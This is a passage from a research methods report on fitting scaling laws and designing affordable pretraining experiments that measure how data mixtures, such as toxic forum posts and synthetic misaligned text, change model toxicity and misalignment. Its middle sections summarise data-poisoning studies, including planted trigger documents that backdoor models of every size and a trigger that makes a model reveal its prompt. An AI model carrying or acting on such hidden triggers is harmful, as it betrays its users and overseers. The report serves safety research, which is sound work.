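L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses on different validation texts, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Accuracy stays near chance while the losses are high, rises as they fall, and then levels off. Each checkpoint provides another set of losses and accuracies, so this step needs little extra training. The curve fitted all 14 benchmarks well, but this took more than 200 validation texts.

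Loss is an unreliable guide to safety because two models can have nearly the same loss and behave differently. After DPO, the models pretrained with 0% and 5% 4chan text had losses of 2.71 and 2.70 on web text, but scored 29.7 and 19.9 for toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts. No smooth function of web-text loss could plausibly predict both scores.

Adding the loss on forum posts would probably separate the two models, because the one trained on such posts should predict them better. But the relationship between loss and toxicity would depend on post-training. Models trained on more forum text were more toxic before DPO but less toxic after it, up to a forum-text share of 10 to 15%. A curve fitted to base models would therefore slope in the wrong direction for post-trained models. Researchers would need to fit the curve to post-trained models and refit it for each post-training recipe.

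An S-curve with a single loss as its input only rises or only falls, so if that loss changes steadily with the share of forum text, the curve can't reproduce toxicity that falls and then rises. Using two losses that move in opposite directions could produce a dip, but nobody has shown that the dip would occur at the right share of forum text.

It may be simpler to skip the loss and fit the safety outcome directly. With t for the share of toxic text, one candidate is

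toxicity = (a₀ + a₁ log N) + (b₀ + b₁ log N)t + (c₀ + c₁ log N)t²

At each model size, this formula is quadratic in the share, and if it has a low point, that point can move as the model grows. The formula has six coefficients, so fitting it requires at least three shares at each of two sizes. A third size is needed to test whether the coefficients change linearly with log N. The formula would still predict only the outcome the researchers measured. In OpenAI's test on a stronger model, an advantage on two-option questions did not carry over to most of the realistic ones.

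### When filtering changes the rate of learning

Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiment provides the best measurements of how a data intervention's effect changes with model size. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. The slowdown grew with model size.

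Rathi and Radford point out that this amounts to a smaller scaling exponent on medical text. To see why, ignore the floor and write the medical loss as aC^−b without filtering and a′C^−b′ with it, where C is training compute. The slowdown is then

(a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

If the exponents are equal, the slowdown is the same at every scale. If b′ is half of b, a hundred times more compute multiplies the slowdown by ten. Shukor and colleagues' joint law fitted well with the same exponents for every mixture, but their language-model experiments varied the shares of whole sources and did not remove one subject from all of them. A law fitted to ordinary mixtures may therefore underestimate the effect of removing a subject.

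The side effects of filtering also changed with model size. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from others. Token filtering made the probes less accurate in small models, but this loss of accuracy shrank as the models grew. A researcher who tested only small models might conclude that filtering makes a subject harder to recognise and control, even though the problem would nearly disappear at the target size.

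This trend may not hold for toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, whereas insults are often made of ordinary words. They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

Corrupted text gives another case in which size matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the training tokens with corrupted ones and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was roughly

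Δ = Cε^a

Both C and a rose with model size, and both also changed during training. A higher C increases the damage from corrupted text, while a higher a reduces it, so whether larger models are more sensitive can depend on the dose. As a hypothetical example, suppose C is 1 and a is 0.8 in a small model, and C is 2 and a is 1 in a large one. When 10% of the text is corrupted, the damage is 16% in the small model and 20% in the large one. When 1% is corrupted, the damage is 2.5% in the small model and 2.0% in the large one.

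The exponent a also determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the dose gets smaller. At the best fit to clean text, the slope of the loss is zero, so a small shift in the parameters raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that shift. If the shift is proportional to ε, then a should be 2, and a tenth of the dose would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues observed exponents that were not whole numbers, and their theory for heavy-tailed data gives values below 2. Small doses would then do more damage than the simple argument implies. They measured general language quality, so their exponents don't apply to toxicity.

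### Should a dose be a share or an amount?

All these laws use each source's share of the training data, but some behaviours depend more on the absolute amount of text. When Souly and colleagues planted documents containing a hidden trigger phrase in the training data, 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested respond to the trigger, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of clean text made little difference.

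Matching a small experiment's data share at larger scale gives a very different mixture from matching its token count. In the 4chan experiment, 10% forum text was about 2.2 billion tokens. A target run of 2 trillion tokens would need 200 billion tokens of forum text to keep the same share, but only 0.11% forum text to keep the same token count.

Ordinary toxicity plausibly depends more on the share of toxic text in the data than the trigger's effect did. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the planted documents supply nearly all the evidence about what follows it, however much other text there is. But insults and polite replies can follow the same sentence, so more polite text should make insults less likely. If a model needs only enough toxic examples to form a clear direction for toxicity, as the work of Merullo and colleagues on factual relations suggests, the number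 of examples could determine how well steering works, while their share determines how toxic the model is without steering.

Three runs at one model size could separate the two:

| Run | All text | Forum share | Forum text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 billion tokens | 10% | 2 billion tokens |
| Long, same share | 200 billion tokens | 10% | 20 billion tokens |
| Long, same amount | 200 billion tokens | 1% | 2 billion tokens |

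The first two runs should show the same effect if the share of forum text determines it, while the first and third should match if the amount does. Longer training also changes a model in other ways, so the researchers should subtract from each run's result that of a run of the same length without forum text. The forum posts should all be distinct, because repetition could otherwise also explain the results.

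Neither unit captures how the text is distributed over training. In their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more planted documents when many were packed into the same training steps. They suggest that the number of separate updates matters. Timing also matters, since Tice and colleagues' base models shifted more when the synthetic text came late, even though there was much less of it.

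### Laws for safety outcomes

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, comes closest to a scaling law for safety, but measures the effort needed to correct a model instead of how it behaves. For each risk, the effort needed to reach a fixed target is

effort = aN^α

Canale finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in a preregistered pilot, meaning the plan was published before the results were seen. The finetuning compute needed scaled as model size to the power α, and a single law for "safety" would have hidden the differences in α between properties. For risky attitudes that models express when asked, α was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much compute. For false answers, α was −0.05, so size made almost no difference. For sycophancy, the estimate was 0.89, which was too uncertain to tell whether compute grows more slowly than model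 size.

Researchers could apply the same approach to a mixture experiment by measuring, for each mixture and model size, how much DPO it takes to bring toxicity below a fixed level. Canale did not vary the pretraining text, so the exponents don't show how a mixture would change the amount of DPO needed.

Canale also proves that if an outcome is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, fits to small models underestimate the exponent at large sizes. Suppose the effort is N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5. A power law fitted to the values at N = 1 and N = 10 has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts 12 at N = 100, but the true value is 20. The second term grows from about 1% of the total at N = 1 to half at N = 100. The same could happen with a toxicity score that adds up several kinds of insult, if one kind grows faster than the rest.

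Comparing finished models of different sizes is a poor substitute for such fits. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) reports that the rate of risky behaviour was 41 percentage points lower in a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters than in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The rate was also 37 points lower in a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, and the 4-point difference between the two Qwen3.5 models was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with the new version, whose training data and post-training may both have changed.

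An average can also hide differences in how much each group benefits from scale. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), the average defence rate in one model family rose from 2% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion, while the standard deviation between demographic groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because groups can't differ much when nearly every defence fails. But the deviation also doubled as a fraction of the average, from about 0.2 to 0.4. A scaling law for toxicity should therefore include separate fits for the main demographic groups.

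None of these works fits toxicity, bias or misaligned choices to model size and pretraining mixture together.

### How to report an extrapolation

Researchers should leave the largest size out of the first fit, write down a prediction for it, and then compare the prediction with the result. A good fit to the smaller runs can't replace this test, as the prediction errors in Shukor and colleagues' study show. Researchers should predict the gap between mixtures as well as each mixture's score, because an error common to all mixtures makes the scores wrong but leaves the gap right. After the comparison, they can refit the law with all sizes to predict the target model. If they fitted the law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and tested it at 3 billion, they have evidence for a threefold extrapolation and should say so when they make predictions for a 70-billion-parameter model.

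Every prediction also needs an interval. For a straight line fitted to n measurements, the 95% prediction interval at x₀ is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where ŷ is the predicted value, s is the scatter around the line and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose a laboratory measures the toxicity gap between two mixtures twice at each of three sizes, 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion parameters, and the scatter is 2 points. On a logarithmic scale of size, the interval is ±6.6 points at 1 billion parameters and ±10.3 at 10 billion. A predicted gap of 8 points at 10 billion would be compatible with no gap at all.

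This interval is valid only if the straight line continues. It does not account for a sudden threshold like the one in the experiments with invented biographies, or for a trend that reverses. Only the held-out size can reveal such a change, and only if the change happens at or below that size.

Finally, the report should state what the fit covered, including the ranges of model sizes, tokens, shares and repetitions, and the post-training recipe. Ge and colleagues give ranges for their law, with shares from 0.07% to 72.56% and up to about 100 billion tokens, and don't guarantee that it holds under extreme conditions. Shukor and colleagues drew their mixtures from a grid that kept every source above a minimum share, such as 10%, so predicting the effect of removing a source would be an extrapolation even at the model sizes they trained. For a safety experiment, the fit should include a share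 of zero.

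## What does each run cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Laboratories usually count computing time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The rule of six operations per parameter and token converts to GPU-hours like this:

GPU-hours = 6 × parameters × tokens / (3,600 × operations per second)

Speed is the hardest part to estimate, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Tice and colleagues report about 449 trillion operations per second for each processor. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens in 15 days with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. That run took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 180 trillion operations per second for each GPU. Estimating a run's cost at both speeds gives a realistic range.

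### Prices for four kinds of run

H100 rental prices change so quickly that any estimate in dollars needs a date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October 2026 prices of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. The first figure gives more weight to large rentals, so a small laboratory may pay closer to the second. The price had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

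Hourly rates in older papers are often too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the industry expected H100 rental prices to drop as newer chips arrived, but from late 2025 demand for H100s held firm or grew. Tice and colleagues assumed $1.75 an hour, or about $35,000 per model. At $2.74 an hour, the same model costs about $55,000.

| Run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
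|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3–0.8 | $1–2 |
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 370–910 | $1,000–2,500 |
| 4chan experiment, one run | 1.2–1.5 × 10²⁰ | at most 192 | at most $530 |
| 4chan experiment, all 12 runs | about 1.6 × 10²¹ | at most 2,304 | at most $6,300 |
| Text about AI, one run | 2.3 × 10²² | about 20,000 | $55,000 |

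The 192 H100-hours are an upper limit, because Li and colleagues report only that each run finished within 12 hours on 16 H100s. The runs used only 20 to 26 billion tokens. At the same speed, 100 billion tokens would take up to about 750 H100-hours, which is within the calculated range.

The calculated time for the proxy is probably too short, because a tiny model has too little computation at each step to keep the processor busy. Allowing two hours is safer. Even at two hours each, sixty proxies would cost less than one run of the 4chan experiment.

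For the largest model, the rule gives about 14,000 hours at the reported speed, and post-training adds at most a few hundred. The reported total was 20,000. The difference may have come from restarts, evaluation and the extra computation that long documents require, which the rule doesn't include. A budget calculated from the rule therefore needs a margin, and about 40% would have been enough in this case.

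The larger study has no repeat runs because of these prices. A second seed for just two of its models, the ones with aligned and misaligned text throughout training, would cost about $110,000.

### Data, post-training and evaluation

Synthetic documents are cheap compared with a training run. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens from commercial models at bulk rates. At that price, all 11 billion tokens of their synthetic text would cost $5,500, a tenth of the cost of one run. Their actual bill may have been different because open models wrote part of the text.

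Post-training adds even less. Their supervised finetuning used about 4 billion tokens and took 100 to 250 H100-hours. DPO took five hours on six B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so those 30 GPU-hours would cost about $290. The researchers had cut the maximum example length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, which left 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times faster. A laboratory that does the same should check that it isn't cutting off the part of an answer where a refusal or warning usually comes.

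Automatic evaluation takes very little compute for models of this size. The 4,174 questions in eight layouts make about 33,000 short prompts. If each has 200 tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter model needs less than ten minutes of H100 time to process them all. Generating long answers takes hours.

Human labels are a bigger expense. At half a minute per output, one person needs about 17 hours to label 200 outputs from each of ten mixtures. Having three people label every output to measure their agreement takes 50 hours in total.

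Nearly all the money therefore goes to pretraining. Adding a second post-training recipe or five more steering strengths barely changes the total, but every new mixture or seed requires another full pretraining run. The cheaper options below are all meant to get more comparisons out of each pretraining run.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments while training a single model, each making a separate change to the training text. Together the changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. One experiment added descriptions of invented people and things, another added mathematics problems, and a third leaked the answers to test questions. Training a new model for each experiment would have taken 28,800 H100-hours instead of 2,880.

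Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same qualitative results:

- When the answers to test questions appeared four times in the training text, the model scored about one point too high on those questions. With 144 repetitions, the excess was 19 points.
- Planted strings made of rare tokens were easier to detect in the finished model than strings of random tokens.
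- A planted trigger phrase made the model reveal its prompt.
- The model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although it had never trained on those exact passages.
- The model's loss on a batch of text improved right after training on it, and much of that improvement then faded.

Bordt and Pawelczyk call these conceptual replications. They used a newer model than the original studies, so the results show that the patterns still appear in a shared run, but not that each effect stays the same size.

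The changes had little effect on the model's general performance. Its validation loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for a model trained without the changes. Its accuracy on 10,000 unrelated test questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the other model.

One experiment could still affect the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever others share its run. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 runs, so they devised a cheaper check:

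1. Take a partly trained model and train a copy of it for a few more steps, with about 1% of the text coming from one experiment.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments on that copy.
3. Repeat this for every experiment, then once more with the text of all of them together.
4. Arrange the changes in a table, with one row for each added text and one column for each outcome. Large numbers off the diagonal mean that one experiment affects another's outcome.

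They first tried the check on ability tests they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the check can detect interference. Among the ten experiments, they found no significant effect of one experiment on another, though the check was unsuitable for one of them, passage completion.

### Why toxicity is harder to share

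Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend shared runs for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the text. They warn against changing a large part of the data or combining experiments that target similar behaviour, and many safety experiments do both.

A fact about a fictional company affects the model's answers only when someone asks about that company, but insults, stories about disobedient AI systems and examples of polite refusals can all affect how a model responds to almost any prompt. If one run contained all three and the model was rude but rarely deceptive, researchers could not tell which text caused which behavior.

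A single run can also measure the effects of several doses when the data being tested are separate facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk could repeat some test answers four times and others 144 times while training one model. But a run has only one overall share of forum text, so it gives only one point on the curve of toxicity against that share.

The check for interference also has gaps for safety, because a few steps of training on a base model can't reveal an interaction that develops slowly or appears only after post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues found such an interaction with safety verdicts, which protected the model reliably only when post-training used them too. A safety version of the check should therefore post-train every copy before measuring outcomes.

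A factorial design is a good compromise for broad behaviours. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight combinations. Training each combination once gives four runs with each change and four without it. Three separate experiments of the same precision would need 16 runs, even with a shared control group. The factorial design also measures interactions between the changes, so researchers don't have to assume there are none.

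### Starting from a late checkpoint

Finishing several copies of a nearly trained model, which Gao and colleagues did to estimate noise, also works for comparing mixtures if each copy finishes on a different one. If k mixtures differ only during the last fraction f of training, the cost in full runs is

(1 − f) + k × f

Ten mixtures that share the first 90% of training take as much compute as 1.9 full runs instead of ten. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, that is 700 to 1,700 H100-hours instead of 3,700 to 9,100.

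An arm that changes only midtraining works the same way. Midtraining made up 50 of the 550 billion tokens in Tice and colleagues' runs, so the arm takes about 1,800 hours once the pretrained model exists. Their shortest version, which adds a stage of 1 billion tokens at the end, takes about 40 hours. With the compute for one full run, they could have repeated a midtraining arm eleven times with different seeds.

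An experiment may be able to reuse an existing pretrained model. Tice and colleagues used a checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* as their unfiltered model, which saved about 18,000 hours. However, their models with synthetic text throughout training saw the web text in a different order, which adds some noise to the comparison. Bordt and Pawelczyk also reused an existing model as their control, but they trained their own model from the same starting weights and on the same batches, apart from the planted text. They had to retrain only the last tenth of the control, because their run was shorter than the original and the learning rate had to be reduced earlier.

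Changing the data only late in training tests a narrower question, and the effect can have the opposite sign from changing it throughout, as it did for misaligned text in Tice and colleagues' post-trained models. This contrast held for all four system prompts they tried and both sets of questions. When the system prompt was an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, for example, the rates on matching questions were 34% for the unfiltered model, 21% with misaligned text throughout, and 42% with misaligned text in midtraining only.

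This contrast relies on a single full-length run, but it is enough reason not to use a midtraining arm as a cheaper way to estimate the effect of including the same text throughout pretraining. Midtraining arms are the right choice for a developer who plans to intervene only in midtraining.

Copies of one checkpoint also share its seed. Two checkpoints from different seeds, with five branches each, would use as much compute as 2.8 runs instead of 1.9, but would at least show whether the result depends on the starting model.

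### Reusing an earlier mixture

Labs often add or replace sources while preparing their data. Chen and colleagues froze the ratios among unchanged sources, which cut the number of proxy runs by 74% and kept 95% of the gain. When they also recalculated the shares of some unchanged sources, they cut the number of runs by 67% and kept 98% of the gain.

Keeping the ratios among existing sources fixed reduces the number of runs because there are fewer shares to vary. Suppose a laboratory has 24 web topics and adds two forums. Chen and colleagues' rule is to do three proxy runs per source, plus three more, so a complete search over all 26 sources takes 81 runs. If the 24 topics keep their ratios, they count as one source, and 12 runs are enough.

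*Chameleon* describes a way to update a mixture with even less compute. The researchers trained one 82-million-parameter proxy, averaged its activations over samples from each source, and gave more weight to sources whose averages resembled those of other sources. Finding a mixture took 0.8 GPU-hours, compared with 56 to train a 684-million-parameter model on it. When new sources arrived, they reused the proxy and only had to compute activations for those sources.

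Both methods were made to find a mixture with low loss or high ability scores. Frozen ratios can't show whether the effect of toxic posts depends on the rest of the mixture. The activations in *Chameleon* show which sources resemble each other, but not how those sources affect toxicity. They might still help a safety researcher choose a matched control, such as a moderated forum whose activations are close to those of the abusive one, though nobody has tested this.

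### Averaging separately trained models

Another shortcut replaces training on a mixture with averaging the parameters of models trained on its parts. Start from a checkpoint with parameters θ₀ and train one copy on web pages and another on forum posts. If training changes the parameters by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the averaged model for shares w₁ and w₂ is

θ = θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂

For a single small training step, averaging the parameters of models trained separately on each source gives exactly the same result as training on the mixture. This is because the gradient on a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients on its sources. Over many steps the results diverge, because each step depends on the parameters the earlier steps produced. Averaging therefore suits short branches from one checkpoint. It usually fails for models trained from different random starting values, because the same parameter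 can have unrelated functions in different models.

Three branches are enough to construct an averaged model for any mixture of three sources, so a researcher could measure toxicity for a hundred mixtures in a day. But those measurements would rest on only three training runs, and they can't be trusted to show how sources interact during training. If a model forms a clear direction for toxicity only by training on insults and polite text together, averaging a model trained on polite text with one trained on insults may not reproduce that direction.

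Researchers can test the averaged models by training on two or three real mixtures and comparing the resulting models with the averaged ones, before and after post-training. If the results agree, the averaged models can help decide which mixtures to train on next.

### A plan for 10,000 H100-hours

The following example plan is for the laboratory with web pages, moderated forum posts and toxic posts. It costs $27,000 to $35,000 at the two October prices, half as much as one of Tice and colleagues' runs.

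| Stage | Runs or models | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening on loss, 30 million parameters | 60 | 120 |
| Ten mixtures with four seeds each, 1 billion parameters | 40 | 7,680 |
| Confirmation at a new mixture, four seeds | 4 | 768 |
| Two post-training recipes for all 44 large models | 88 | 528 |
| Evaluation of base and post-trained models | 132 | 264 |
| Reserve, including three failed runs | – | 640 |

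The 60 small runs cover 20 mixtures with three seeds each. The laboratory uses them only to rule out mixtures with an unacceptable loss before the larger runs. Models this small can't show how well steering works or whether a model would deceive its developer.

The estimate for each larger run is 192 hours, the maximum for the 4chan experiment. Every run trains on 20 billion tokens in total, so training length can't explain the differences between mixtures. Sixteen H100s would finish the 40 runs in 20 days.

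Nine of the ten mixtures are those in the two-forum example, which replace either web pages or moderated posts with toxic ones. The tenth is 50% web pages, 25% moderated posts and 25% toxic posts, and the analysis depends on it. The other nine all lie on two straight lines, one with no moderated posts and one with 25% forum posts in total. With x₂ for the moderated share and x₃ for the toxic share, the expression

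x₂ × (x₂ + x₃ − 0.25)

is zero on both lines. Researchers could add any multiple of it to a second-order surface without changing the fit to those nine mixtures. Only the tenth mixture can determine that last coefficient.

The second-order Scheffé model has six coefficients, so ten mixtures leave four degrees of freedom to test whether the model's form fits the data. The repeats provide another 30 to estimate the noise. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the plan has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4 points between two mixtures. If it is 4.4 points, the gap would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

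If the laboratory mainly wants to compare each mixture with its usual one, it should repeat the usual mixture more often. Thirteen runs of that mixture and three of each of the other nine also total 40. This lowers the standard error of each comparison with the usual mixture by 9%, but makes comparisons among the other nine less precise.

The laboratory won't know the noise in advance, so it should start with three mixtures and four seeds each. These 12 runs take 2,304 hours and give nine degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is then about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the noise is small, two or three seeds for each remaining mixture may be enough, and the hours saved can go to more mixtures. If it is large, the laboratory should test fewer mixtures with more seeds.

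The confirmation runs come last. After fitting the surface, the laboratory chooses a mixture it has not trained on, such as the predicted low point, and writes down the predicted toxicity and loss with their intervals. It then tests those predictions with four new runs.

### When the question is yes or no

If the laboratory only wants to know whether replacing ten percentage points of moderated posts with toxic posts makes the post-trained model less toxic, it needs just two mixtures, 75/25/0 and 75/15/10 (web/moderated/toxic). It can skip the screening runs and the other eight mixtures.

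The same 7,680 hours are enough to train two mixtures with 20 seeds each. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest gap the experiment can reliably detect then falls from about 4 points to 1.8.

That may be more precision than anyone needs. If only a gap of at least 5 points would change the decision, four runs of each mixture are enough at this noise level, and the eight runs would take 1,536 hours. The laboratory could save the rest of the budget or train the eight models on 100 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, which would take 3,000 to 7,300 hours. Longer training would make the models more like a product, which is probably more useful here than 16 extra seeds per mixture. The noise may differ in longer runs, so the laboratory should measure it again.

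Comparing only two mixtures would not measure the effects of other data shares, so this design makes sense only when the developer has already chosen the share it would use.

### What to write down before training

With ten mixtures, two recipes and several outcomes, researchers can nearly always find some comparison that looks impressive. Advance registration limits this. The researchers write down their main decisions in a dated document that others can check later, before the first run starts. For the plan above, it could contain the following entries:

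| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Average Toxigen score after the first DPO recipe, with a named version of the classifier |
| Limit on side effects | Loss on web text may rise by at most 0.02 |
| Displaced source | Moderated posts for the main comparison, web pages for the second |
| Exclusions | Replace a run if its final loss is more than 0.05 above the median for its mixture |
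| Stopping rule | Four seeds per mixture, which may change once, after the first 12 runs, based only on the noise |

The main outcome has to be specific. Tice and colleagues tested each post-trained model with four system prompts on two sets of questions, giving eight misalignment rates per model. They published all eight, so readers can see that the main pattern doesn't depend on the prompt. A researcher who picked one rate after seeing all eight could easily pick the one with the largest gap.

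Naming the displaced source in advance matters for the same reason. If only one of the two replacements shows a benefit, the researchers may be tempted to call it the main comparison and the other a side result.

A laboratory should exclude runs based on their loss curves alone, before anyone scores the models for safety. If the noise is 2 points, a researcher who finds a reason to drop the most toxic of four runs lowers the mixture's mean toxicity by 0.7 points on average, even if nothing was wrong with that run. The limit of 0.05 in the table is an example. A laboratory should set its own limit from the spread of losses in its earlier runs and apply it to every mixture.

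Without a stopping rule, researchers can keep adding seeds until the result is significant. Testing at the 5% level at four equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 13%. To avoid this, researchers can test only once, at the end, or divide the 5% among the four tests, so that each needs a p-value below 0.0125. Adjusting the number of seeds after the first 12 runs is much less risky if whoever decides sees only the estimated noise and not which mixture is ahead.

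A processor shortage may end the experiment early, or Perspective may shut down before the last models are ready. If the plan changes, the researchers should report the date, the reason, and whether they had already seen any safety scores. They can still report analyses they thought of later if they label them exploratory.
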